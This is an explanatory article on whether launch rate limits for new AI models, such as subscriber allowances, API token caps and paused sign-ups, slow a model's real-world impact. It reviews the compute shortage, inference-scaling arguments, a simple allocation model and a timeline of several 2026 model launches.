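# Do launch rate limits on new AI models slow their real-world impact, or only ration casual use?

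## What is a launch rate limit?

A launch rate limit, or launch limit, is a cap that an AI company puts on the use of a new model in the first weeks after its release because the company lacks the computing capacity to meet demand. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A rate limit is any cap on how much one account may use a model in a set time. Most rate limits stay in force all year, but at a launch the company may tighten them, shrink the allowance for the newest model or stop taking new customers.

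Launch rate limits inconvenience customers in the first weeks after a release. People disagree about whether they also slow the real-world impact of a new model, which can be far more capable than the one before it. The answer depends on what the limits count and which users they stop.

### Why every request uses scarce chips

A language model handles text as tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. Companies measure and bill usage by the token, counting both the input (the question, any documents, and the earlier conversation) and the output. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A company trains a model once but runs it for every request.

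*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much text the world's AI chips can produce. It divides the work into two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for each token in memory. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they must fetch the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and the stored results for all the text so far. Providers handle many requests together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all, but this helps only up to a point. For a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, Epoch AI calculated that requests with 8,000 input tokens exhaust the chips' arithmetic capacity at about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, each extra user slows down the rest. With 25,000 input tokens, the limit falls to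 about 130 users.

The flat monthly fee, common on the internet, fits AI badly. The policy researcher Lennart Heim, interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, said that a heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light one, whereas using an AI model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Ten times as many people, each using it ten times as heavily, would need close to a hundred times the compute. No company can add that much compute in the week of a launch, because the few factories that make the memory are fully booked and the makers of power-plant turbines are slow to expand. Building far ahead of demand is also dangerous. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather lose some customers in the short term than bankrupt the company by overestimating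 demand.

### Why an agent uses more than a chat

An agent is a model running in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, reads the result and picks the next step, until it has finished the task. Each pass through the loop is a new request that includes the history of the task so far.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. Each instruction from a developer led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses. At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. Dividing the totals gives an average of about 1.4 million input tokens and fewer than 5,000 output tokens per instruction. But the median instruction needed only one follow-up call, while the top one percent needed 86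 or more.

Estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chats vary widely. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents working together uses about 15 times as many. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults and found that an average repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. The two comparisons measure different things, because Bai and colleagues compared long repair jobs with short conversations and counted the history again at every pass, while Anthropic used its own data from mid-2025.

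Token counts also overstate how much work the chips do. Providers can cache the results of processing earlier text instead of computing them again. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, at roughly a tenth of the normal price. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one agentic request, with a typical prompt of 68,000 tokens instead of about 1,000, takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary request if nothing is cached, and 4.8 times as much with caching. The estimate is based on openly available models, so it is only a rough guide to the newest commercial ones. It also covers a single request, and an agent makes many per task.

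Longer inputs greatly reduce the total supply of output tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if every request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000, a length it used to represent agents. It also estimated that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, and called these estimates highly uncertain.

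### The forms a limit takes

Businesses and programmers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests. API limits apply per minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* at the start of December 2026, a customer on the lowest standard tier was allowed 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2. The token limits for Claude Opus 5.5 were four times as high. Fable's token limits on the top standard tier were eight times those on the lowest. Input tokens read from the cache do not count toward the limit, so a customer with a cap of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of its input in the cache can process 10 million. This helps agents, which mostly resend the same history.

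Several caps apply at once, and whichever one a customer reaches first limits their use. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, who could reach the request cap with 20 requests of 100 tokens each while using only 2,000 tokens. Monthly spending caps also apply, from $500 on Anthropic's lowest standard tier to $200,000 on its highest. Customers on the lowest tier will probably reach the spending cap first. One who generated 100,000 tokens a minute around the clock would reach 144 million a day and, even at $5 per million, spend more than $500 within the first day.

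Both companies also limit how fast a customer's traffic may grow, which affects anyone who moves a large workload to a new model all at once. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic grows tenfold in about an hour and a half, so a growth limit alone delays a switch by hours.

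Subscribers instead have an allowance, the amount of use their monthly fee covers in a set period. Most paid Claude plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The five-hour limit starts with the first message and resets in full five hours later, while the weekly limit resets at a fixed time. The Max plan includes five times the use of the cheaper Pro plan and has a separate weekly limit for Fable. How quickly subscribers use up their allowance depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how much effort they ask the model to put in. Anthropic may change the limits to manage capacity, and it can also reduce how much use fits within the same five-hour period. In late March 2026, after Anthropic made sessions use up the allowance faster at peak times, some heavy users hit their five-hour limit within 20 minutes, Scientific American reported.

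A message cap, say 50 every three hours, is cruder because a one-line question counts the same as a request to summarise a book. Usage credits let subscribers continue after they have used up their allowance. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, they pay the API's normal rates until they exhaust their prepaid balance or reach a monthly spending limit.

Finally, a company can close sign-ups or put applicants on a waiting list, while existing customers keep the access they had.

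### How a refilling allowance works

Many API limits use a method called the token bucket. Each customer has a bucket of fixed size that refills with tokens at a steady rate. Each request uses some of the tokens, and the provider refuses a request if the bucket holds too few for it. The term comes from computer networking and is older than language models, so the tokens need not be units of text, though in limits on language models they can be.

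Suppose a bucket holds 60,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second. A customer with a full bucket sends a request for 50,000 tokens, which passes and leaves 10,000. A request for 30,000 immediately afterwards fails. Twenty seconds later the bucket holds 30,000, so the same request passes and empties it. If the customer then sends nothing for a minute, the bucket fills up again, but it never holds more than 60,000.

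Over any *T* seconds, a customer can use at most *B* + *rT* tokens, where *B* is the size of the bucket and *r* is the rate at which it refills. Here, that allows 70,000 tokens in ten seconds. The bucket prevents the spikes possible under a limit that resets every minute, where a customer could use 60,000 tokens just before the reset and another 60,000 just after it. Over a day, the refill rate matters far more than the bucket's size, because the full bucket supplies 60,000 tokens at the start and refills supply another 86.4 million. A per-minute limit therefore spreads work over minutes, and it reduces the total done in a day only if the customer wants more than the refill rate supplies.

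### Capacity limits, safety-based restrictions and prices

A capacity limit exists because a company has too few chips, though it is easily mistaken for a precaution or a price. It restricts people who want more than their share and, when sign-ups close, people who came late. The company lifts it when new chips arrive or demand drops, whether or not anyone outside the company has adjusted to the model.

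A safety-based restriction limits who may use a model, or for what purposes, because of what the model can do. For example, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. Such a restriction can exclude a large company willing to pay any sum while admitting a small group of vetted security researchers. Adding chips doesn't lift it, because the developer must first decide that its safeguards are good enough or that the danger was smaller than it feared.

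A price excludes people who can't pay it or don't find the work worth the money. It comes down when costs fall or a competitor charges less. Heim expects markets to eventually resolve the shortage through higher prices, but he thinks the companies prefer rate limits for now so that everybody can use the product.

The companies' own explanations blur these distinctions. Anthropic says its API limits are meant both to prevent misuse and to manage capacity, and OpenAI lists protection against abuse alongside fair access and server load. But OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it, and even a weak chatbot would need protection against that. Such a cap is not a safety-based restriction in the sense above, even if it happens to slow down someone with worse intentions.

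Depending on the product, paying extra can buy faster answers or more usage. With OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, a customer pays extra for answers up to 2.5 times as fast from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but fast requests count towards the same rate limits as ordinary ones. Anthropic's usage credits let subscribers who can afford them pay to continue past their limit. With reserved capacity, customers go further and buy throughput in advance.

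### When a limit binds

A limit binds when it makes a user do less than they otherwise would, and many limits do not bind. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, it estimated that they would apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new cap changed nothing for nearly everyone else, although the existing five-hour limit stayed in place (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*).

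A cap that affects only one user in twenty might hold back a large part of total use, because use can be very uneven. Anthropic mentioned one customer who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of use on a $200 plan. Among the developers that Zhu and colleagues followed, the median session would have cost $0.61 at API prices and the average session $9.70, because a few very long sessions used most of the tokens.

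The effect of a cap depends on what users would have done without it, which is much harder to observe than the cap itself. Counting refused requests is not enough to measure it. A user who gets an error, waits a minute and then finishes the job has lost only a minute. Another may do less without ever seeing an error. Tech Brew described power users who rearranged their working days around peak hours and reset times. Someone who switches to a smaller model, or to a rival's, loses only the difference between the two models.

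### Two arguments about launch limits

The smoothing argument holds that launch limits spread out the effects of a capability jump, which is a large gain in what the best model can do from one release to the next. If chips are short, the new model can do only a limited amount of work in its first weeks, however many people want it. Its effects on jobs, security and public life then arrive over weeks or months, which gives institutions time to notice and respond.

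According to the casual-use argument, launch limits mainly restrict low-stakes consumer use and barely affect the most consequential use. A student with a monthly subscription runs out of messages, but a large company can pay for guaranteed service, a well-funded criminal group can open more accounts, and the lab that built the model has had it on its own machines since before the release.

Which argument is closer to the truth may depend on the type of user. Consumers have free accounts or subscriptions, while businesses buy usage in bulk, often through the API. Misusers want the model for fraud, hacking or worse, and the well-funded ones matter most here. The lab also uses its own models for research, engineering and operations, which takes up chips that could otherwise serve customers.

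## How could rationing at launch slow a model's impact?

A company can release a model much faster than it can build the chips to run it, and the smoothing argument depends on this difference. As long as customers want more than the existing chips can supply, the model's effects can grow only as fast as capacity does.

### Chips arrive slowly

Power supplies and chip deliveries are also bottlenecks, along with memory factories and turbine makers. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, quotes the head of the cloud company Vultr as saying that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. In October, Kawale and Srivastav (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* that Indian companies were waiting three to four months for chips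 they had ordered.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may arrive in the near term. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reports that by November 2026 money and politics had become bigger obstacles than equipment and energy, because lenders had grown wary and American voters had turned against new data centres.

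Demand for computing power has grown faster than supply. According to the Hindustan Times, traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reported that supply had still not caught up by November, based on remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD.

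A lab can give a new model more computing power without adding to its total, by taking chips from something else. In spring 2026 OpenAI began closing its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products that would run on a new model. Chips also become available as customers move off older models, and a lab can take some from its own research. Lennart Heim pointed out in Scientific American that use peaks when people are awake, so customers who can wait may find spare capacity at night.

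Customers can also switch to another lab's model. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model for his company's agent product, but he switched to an OpenAI model because Anthropic's service kept going down. A shortage at one lab therefore delays only the work that rival models can't do well enough.

### Fewer copies of a stronger model

The shortage described so far comes from too many customers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives another reason to expect one. He starts from the fact that a developer can improve a model's performance either by spending more compute on training, which is done once, or by letting the model use more inference compute on each task, for instance to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

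A lab that has just trained a frontier model can use its vast number of chips to run copies of the model. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there could be millions of copies. But if the improvement came from using 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number 100 times more slowly. Either way, on the day of release the model could take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally strong model whose improvement came from training.

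Ord's rule of thumb for comparing the two routes adds the growth in training compute to 0.7 times the growth in inference compute, with both measured in factors of ten. A hundredfold increase in inference compute is two factors of ten, which count as 1.4, so it improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute. He warns against relying on the formula too heavily, because extra inference helps much more with some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, than with others.

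Running costs matter most for the first human-level systems. Under the older pattern, Ord expected these systems to cost much less than human workers, so their owners could run them at a profit and use the profit to rent chips for more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of a task by up to ten times, so these systems may cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, and developers could demonstrate them to political leaders, before they had much effect on the world.

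Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the same argument with numbers in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He imagined a lab with $15 million worth of compute an hour and AI systems that match top experts but cost $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as the experts. The lab could run 5,000 of these systems. Because they work around the clock, each does the work of about four people, for a total of 20,000 human equivalents. Earlier estimates ran to tens or hundreds of millions, on the reasoning that a cluster large enough to train such a model can run a huge number of copies afterwards. The same reasoning appears in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Greenblatt called his calculation low-effort, and every input is a guess.

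There is fair evidence that strong performance needs a lot of inference. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord found that training a model to reason added 6 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems when its answers stayed the same length. Letting it reason up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost, added another 28. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks had risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price per token generally fell. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the measured performance of frontier models still depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. It also warns that a model may seem to stop improving only because the test limits its time or steps.

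The cost of using a model rises most steeply near the limit of what it can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used test results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, and labs have since replaced all the models he looked at. If the pattern holds, though, few customers can afford to use a new model's most impressive abilities at first.

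Ord also describes how the effect could reverse. A lab could use a lot of inference compute internally to produce excellent answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and its final version played at roughly professional level even without searching through possible moves. A language model built like this would be strong and cheap to run on the day of its release, and outsiders would have seen little of the progress beforehand. Ord expects this to produce a more abrupt shock. The revised version of his essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), adds that no lab had yet visibly succeeded with the method on language models, which should raise doubts about it.

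### How long the costs stay high

The expensive phase may be short. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Greenblatt thinks the phase when systems are few and expensive might last three months or less.

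People disagreed about this before there was any compute crunch. In *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a forum discussion from the time of GPT-3, one participant thought a lack of hardware would slow down a human-level model that appeared suddenly, though probably not for long. Another recalled that for a few months in 2016, Go programs cost more to run than human Go masters.

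The smoothing argument concerns the first weeks after a release, so a few months would be plenty for it. At the rates Epoch AI gives, costs fall by only 22% to 30% in eight weeks, which won't close the gap if demand is twice what the chips can supply. But the price of a similar ability drops at once when a lab releases a much smaller model trained on a large model's answers, a method called distillation.

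### Time to adapt

OpenAI also wanted gradual change before the shortage began. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the company's approach to AGI, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems because it thought a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. It thought this would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, to experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and to adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI (2023) repeated the passage in a presentation that October.

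OpenAI kept to this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company had come to see AGI as the result of steady improvement and wanted to learn from systems already in use, and remarked that this suited its commercial strategy. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* used the term "AI resilience" for the people and organisations that help society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption from AI. It compared them with the seatbelts and other protections that made cars broadly beneficial.

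OpenAI argued for frequent releases, which make each jump in capability smaller. A launch limit instead slows the spread of a jump that has already happened, and it may even work against what OpenAI wanted. People learn about a model by using it. If the limits shut out ordinary subscribers while large customers carry on, the model has its impact at nearly full speed and the public gets less experience of it. More people can learn about a model through a small daily allowance for everyone than through a closed waiting list.

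Expensive inference could also give early warning of dangerous abilities. A participant in the forum discussion *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* suggested testing whether a future model might have a dangerous ability by giving the current model 100 times as much inference compute. If someone ran this test, found such an ability and published the result, people would know about it before it became common.

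### Who gets the scarce capacity

Ord's argument is mainly about how much work a model can do in total. He mentions that richer users will be able to buy better answers, but he doesn't discuss what this means for the first weeks after launch. A simple model shows how much it matters which users the company serves first.

Divide the users into groups. Group *i* demands *D*ᵢ units of use a day and receives *x*ᵢ, and each unit it receives has an impact of *v*ᵢ. No group receives more than it demands, and the sum of all the *x*ᵢ cannot exceed the capacity *K*. The total impact is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ. Limits then suppress two different things:

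- share of use suppressed = 1 − (sum of *x*ᵢ) / (sum of *D*ᵢ)
- share of impact suppressed = 1 − (sum of *v*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ) / (sum of *v*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ)

If every group loses the same proportion of its use, the limits suppress equal shares of use and impact. If the cuts fall mostly on groups whose use has little impact per unit, the limits suppress a much larger share of use than of impact.

In this invented example, consumers demand 60 units a day with an impact of 1 per unit, developers demand 25 with an impact of 4, and enterprises demand 15 with an impact of 10. Without rationing, the company would serve all 100 units, and the total impact would be 60 + 100 + 150 = 310. Consumers would account for 60% of the use but 19% of the impact, while enterprises would account for 15% of the use and 48% of the impact.

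Now suppose the company can serve only 50 units. If it cuts everyone's use by half, the impact also halves, to 155. If it serves the highest-impact users first, enterprises and developers get everything they want and consumers get the remaining 10 units. The impact is then 150 + 100 + 10 = 260, so a limit that removes half of all use removes only 16% of the impact. With a capacity of 30, enterprises get all 15 of their units but developers get only 15 of their 25, and the impact is 210. The table extends the example to smaller capacities.

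| Capacity (demand is 100) | Impact with equal cuts | Impact with priority for high-impact use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 155 (50% suppressed) | 260 (16% suppressed) |
| 30 | 93 (70% suppressed) | 210 (32% suppressed) |
| 15 | 46.5 (85% suppressed) | 150 (52% suppressed) |
| 5 | 15.5 (95% suppressed) | 50 (84% suppressed) |
| 1 | 3.1 (99% suppressed) | 10 (97% suppressed) |

The order of service also changes how long the delay lasts. Suppose capacity starts at 50 and grows by 5 units a week. With equal cuts, half of the full impact arrives at once and the rest over ten weeks, reaching 90% after eight weeks, when capacity is 90. With priority, 84% arrives at once, and the impact reaches 279, or 90% of the full amount, in just under four weeks, when capacity is 69. The delay then affects mainly consumers.

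In this example, the smoothing argument depends on how the company allocates capacity, unless capacity is very tight. When the company can meet half of the demand, the argument works well under equal cuts and badly under priority. When it can meet only 1%, as in Ord's case of a hundredfold increase in inference, who gets priority hardly matters, because even the most favoured users get very little. A model that is 100 times too expensive to run widely would spread slowly whoever was served first, but a limit that turns some subscribers away for an afternoon is a much milder shortage, so it supports the argument less.

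### What the model leaves out

Companies know what customers pay and which product they come through, but they don't know the impact of each use and don't ration by it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said during the spring 2026 shortage that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of social impact. A company may pay a lot for a model that rewrites its marketing emails, while a student on a cheap plan may build a tool that thousands of people use.

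Suppose the invented figures were reversed, so that consumer use had an impact of 10 per unit and enterprise use an impact of 1. The full impact would be 715. If the company could serve 50 units and still put enterprises first, then developers, the impact would be 215. The limits would suppress 70% of the full impact, more than equal cuts would. So rationing by price weakens the smoothing argument only if the customers who pay the most also have the most impact. This is plausible for some effects, such as the replacement of office workers, and less so for others, such as cheating in schools.

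The model also adds up effects that aren't additive. If one security team uses an AI model to find a flaw in a widely used program, a second team that finds the same flaw contributes almost nothing. Wages may hardly change when one employer automates a job, but drop when a hundred do. A program that an AI model writes once can run for years without using the AI model again. Distillation is the extreme case, because fairly little use of an expensive AI model can produce a cheap one that serves millions.

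The demand figures are also uncertain. Many firms adopt new tools slowly, so they may want much less in the first weeks than they eventually will, and a limit can't delay use that nobody has asked for yet. Since users can fall back on other models, *v*ᵢ should include only what the new one adds. The averages also hide large differences within each group. If a few enterprise tasks have an impact of 1,000 rather than 10, serving 1% of demand could preserve most of the impact.

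Some harms need only a small amount of use. In the revised version of his essay, Ord gives the example of someone seeking information on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who wants very good performance on a handful of tasks. Halving a model's total use would not stop that person unless the cut happened to reduce their own use.

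## Who was held back at recent launches, and for how long?

In 2026, launch limits mainly affected monthly subscribers and people who wanted to subscribe. The companies often changed their rules, once hours before a deadline, so some press reports soon went out of date.

### The squeeze in spring

The shortage was already serious before the summer's new models appeared. Anthropic's peak-hour rule of late March was not tied to a release. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, paying customers also faced outages, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's caps by saying it would double its own limits. A subscriber who reached Claude's limit could therefore switch to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and get more use there than before.

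Anthropic loosened its limits in May, once new capacity had arrived. It doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on 6 May, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)*. This let developers work in longer bursts, but the weekly limit still capped their total use. From 13 May, most paying subscribers got 50% more weekly use of Claude Code under Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, while people on the free plan got nothing extra.

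### Claude Fable 5: generous first, tighter later

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, on terms described in Tiny Core Studios' *Claude Fable 5 puts Anthropic's capacity trade-offs in public view* (2026). API customers could use the model at once, for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Paid subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June. From 23 June they would need usage credits, unless Anthropic found enough capacity to extend the offer.

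Anthropic planned to give subscribers the most access in the first two weeks and less afterwards. The argument that rate limits smooth a model's impact depends on the opposite, with little use at first and more once people have had time to adjust.

The plan ended within the week, when Anthropic suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls. The suspension was unrelated to its supply of chips. The model returned on 1 July. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that it had a new cap and a new classifier, a program that screens requests and may block harmless ones. The cap let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

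Anthropic then postponed the move to credits twice, from 7 July to 12 July and then to 19 July. Android Authority (2026) reported that the first extension came only hours before the deadline. Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic had originally cited a shortage of compute and wanted to see how much demand there was before committing. He attributed the second delay to competition, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was now about as good as Fable and OpenAI seemed confident that it could keep serving the model to subscribers.

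On 18 July Anthropic announced that subscribers to Max, which costs $100 or $200 a month, and holders of premium seats on the Team plan for businesses would keep Fable permanently, still for up to half of their weekly allowance. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan and holders of standard Team seats would have to use credits from 20 July. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison argued that competition had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay Max prices for a plan without Anthropic's best model. By then Fable had been included in the Pro plan for about three weeks in all, longer than Anthropic first promised.

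Anthropic gave each of them $100 of credit to soften the change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, they had to claim it by 2 August and spend it by 17 September. At Fable 5's prices and with most of the input cached, an average instruction from the developers that Zhu and colleagues followed would cost about $2.20, so $100 would pay for about 45 such instructions, or far more short questions.

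Anthropic extended its 50% bonus on ordinary limits to 31 August, according to its notice, so Claude Code users kept the higher limit for another six weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* had reported that ordinary limits would also fall by a third on 20 July, when the bonus was due to end.

The rules for Fable have stayed much the same since. They also cover Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, and Fable 5.2, released later in the autumn, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Free accounts have no access to any of the three. Pro subscribers pay by the token, apart from a temporary offer of extra use at the launch of Fable 5.2. For them, price has replaced the launch limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth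 less than Fable 5 cost in June.

### Kimi K3: closed sign-ups and open weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July. The Indian Express quoted the company as saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity and that it wanted to protect the service for existing subscribers. Moonshot said it would add capacity and reopen sign-ups in batches but gave no dates for them, so the length of the pause is unknown.

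Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July, eight days after the pause began. It would then no longer be able to ration the model, because other companies could run it on their own chips and sell access. Moonshot could still turn people away from its own website, but it couldn't take the published files back.

Chips remain scarce after that, so customers may still have to wait. But each chip owner then decides whom to serve, and anyone who owns or rents enough chips needs nobody's permission. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, like the one in Epoch AI's example, would cost about $290 an hour to rent at the spring price. A company or well-funded group could afford that, but most individual subscribers would still depend on someone else's service.

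### GPT-6 Astra: the waiting list and the $200 plan

OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to widen access over the following days, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), which give no reason for the staged release. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reported that the company wanted time to add computing capacity, though it was also restricting some of Astra's cybersecurity features on safety grounds.

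Subscribers waited less than a week. By 9 September, OpenAI had made Astra available in ChatGPT's voice feature, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on ChatGPT and Codex, was describing demand as unprecedented. OpenAI compensated subscribers for the delay with free resets, which restore a used-up allowance. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* lists three resets for eligible subscribers, two issued on 3 and 4 September that they could save for later and an automatic one on 7 September. New customers who signed up on the evening of the launch could also qualify.

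On 10 September, a week after the launch, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 Pro plan to new customers and to subscribers who wanted to upgrade. Sottiaux said this plan put the most strain on the company's systems and that OpenAI wanted to take the smallest step that would keep access broad. Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, filling in forms and moving between web pages, and it can use up an allowance faster than OpenAI's previous flagship.

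The pause stopped the number of heavy users from growing, but existing Pro subscribers could use as much as before. Anyone who badly wanted Astra had already had a week to sign up, and those who came too late could still choose a cheaper plan. OpenAI described the $100 plan as having five times the limits of the $20 Plus plan, and the $200 plan as having twenty times, so a late customer could get a quarter of the $200 plan's usage for half the price.

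OpenAI had done something similar in November 2023, when it stopped selling Plus because demand surged after its first developer conference. Osmonbekov notes that the company's computing capacity grew more than ninefold, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI still couldn't serve everyone who wanted Astra.

OpenAI later reopened the $200 plan. Its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives no reopening date, but it sets different terms for people who had the plan at some point between 22 September and 10 a.m. Pacific time on 29 September. The cut-off suggests that sales resumed on 29 September, 19 days after they stopped. New subscribers paid the same $200 for a smaller allowance, which OpenAI attributed to more efficient models. Existing subscribers were to move to the smaller allowance after 29 October.

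In a later version of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI cancelled the cut for existing subscribers and doubled the smaller allowance to match theirs. It also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 plan and on a new $500 plan, but left the cheaper Plus plan unchanged.

### The five-hour limit on Plus

Plus subscribers had a separate limit, which began before Astra. Notebookcheck reported that on 13 July, around the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had dropped the five-hour limit for Codex and for Work, its agent for longer tasks. For the next six weeks, subscribers had only a weekly limit. OpenAI restored the five-hour limit on 25 August, nine days before it launched Astra.

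In remarks quoted by tbreak, Sottiaux gave two reasons for the five-hour limit. He said it spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company offer more use per week. He also said many Plus subscribers were new and used up a whole week's allowance by accident. Pro subscribers were exempt.

The limit mattered more once Astra launched. OpenAI estimated that a Plus subscriber could send Astra 5 to 45 messages in five hours, compared with 15 to 150 for GPT-6 Sol, the next model down. Subscribers who reach the limit can wait, buy credits or, in some countries, pay for an instant reset. Switching to a weaker model at that point doesn't help, because the models share one allowance.

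### GPT-6.2: an accidental launch discount

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Nine days later, Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reported that the company had corrected a billing mistake it made at the launch. As a result, subscribers would reach their limits up to 40% faster with the Astra version and 25% faster with Sol. If the same task uses 40% more of the allowance, the allowance covers 29% less work with Astra, and the equivalent loss with Sol is 20%.

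The mistake gave subscribers extra use during the days when a launch limit should have held them back. For at least the third time in six months, a company had allowed more use at launch than a few weeks later.

On 3 November, TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* reported that OpenAI also planned to merge the separate ChatGPT and Codex allowances for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. The change was due in December, as OpenAI moved Work's abilities into ordinary ChatGPT. Complicated tasks would use more of the allowance, and everyday conversations with the fast Instant model would use none. OpenAI said most subscribers shouldn't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but it hadn't disclosed the size of the new allowance.

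### How long the limits lasted

| Release | Limit began | Who was limited | How | Reason given | When it eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late March | Claude subscribers | Allowance ran down faster at peak times | Too little capacity | Claude Code's five-hour limits doubled on 6 May, after about six weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 1 July | Paying Claude subscribers | At most half of the weekly allowance for Fable | Too little capacity | Still in force on Max after the launch of Fable 5.2 |
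| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 20 July | Pro subscribers and standard Team seats | Fable only with usage credits | Too little capacity | Still in force after the launch of Fable 5.2, apart from a temporary offer |
| Kimi K3, 16 July | 19 July | New subscribers | Sign-ups paused | Demand close to capacity | In batches, dates unknown |
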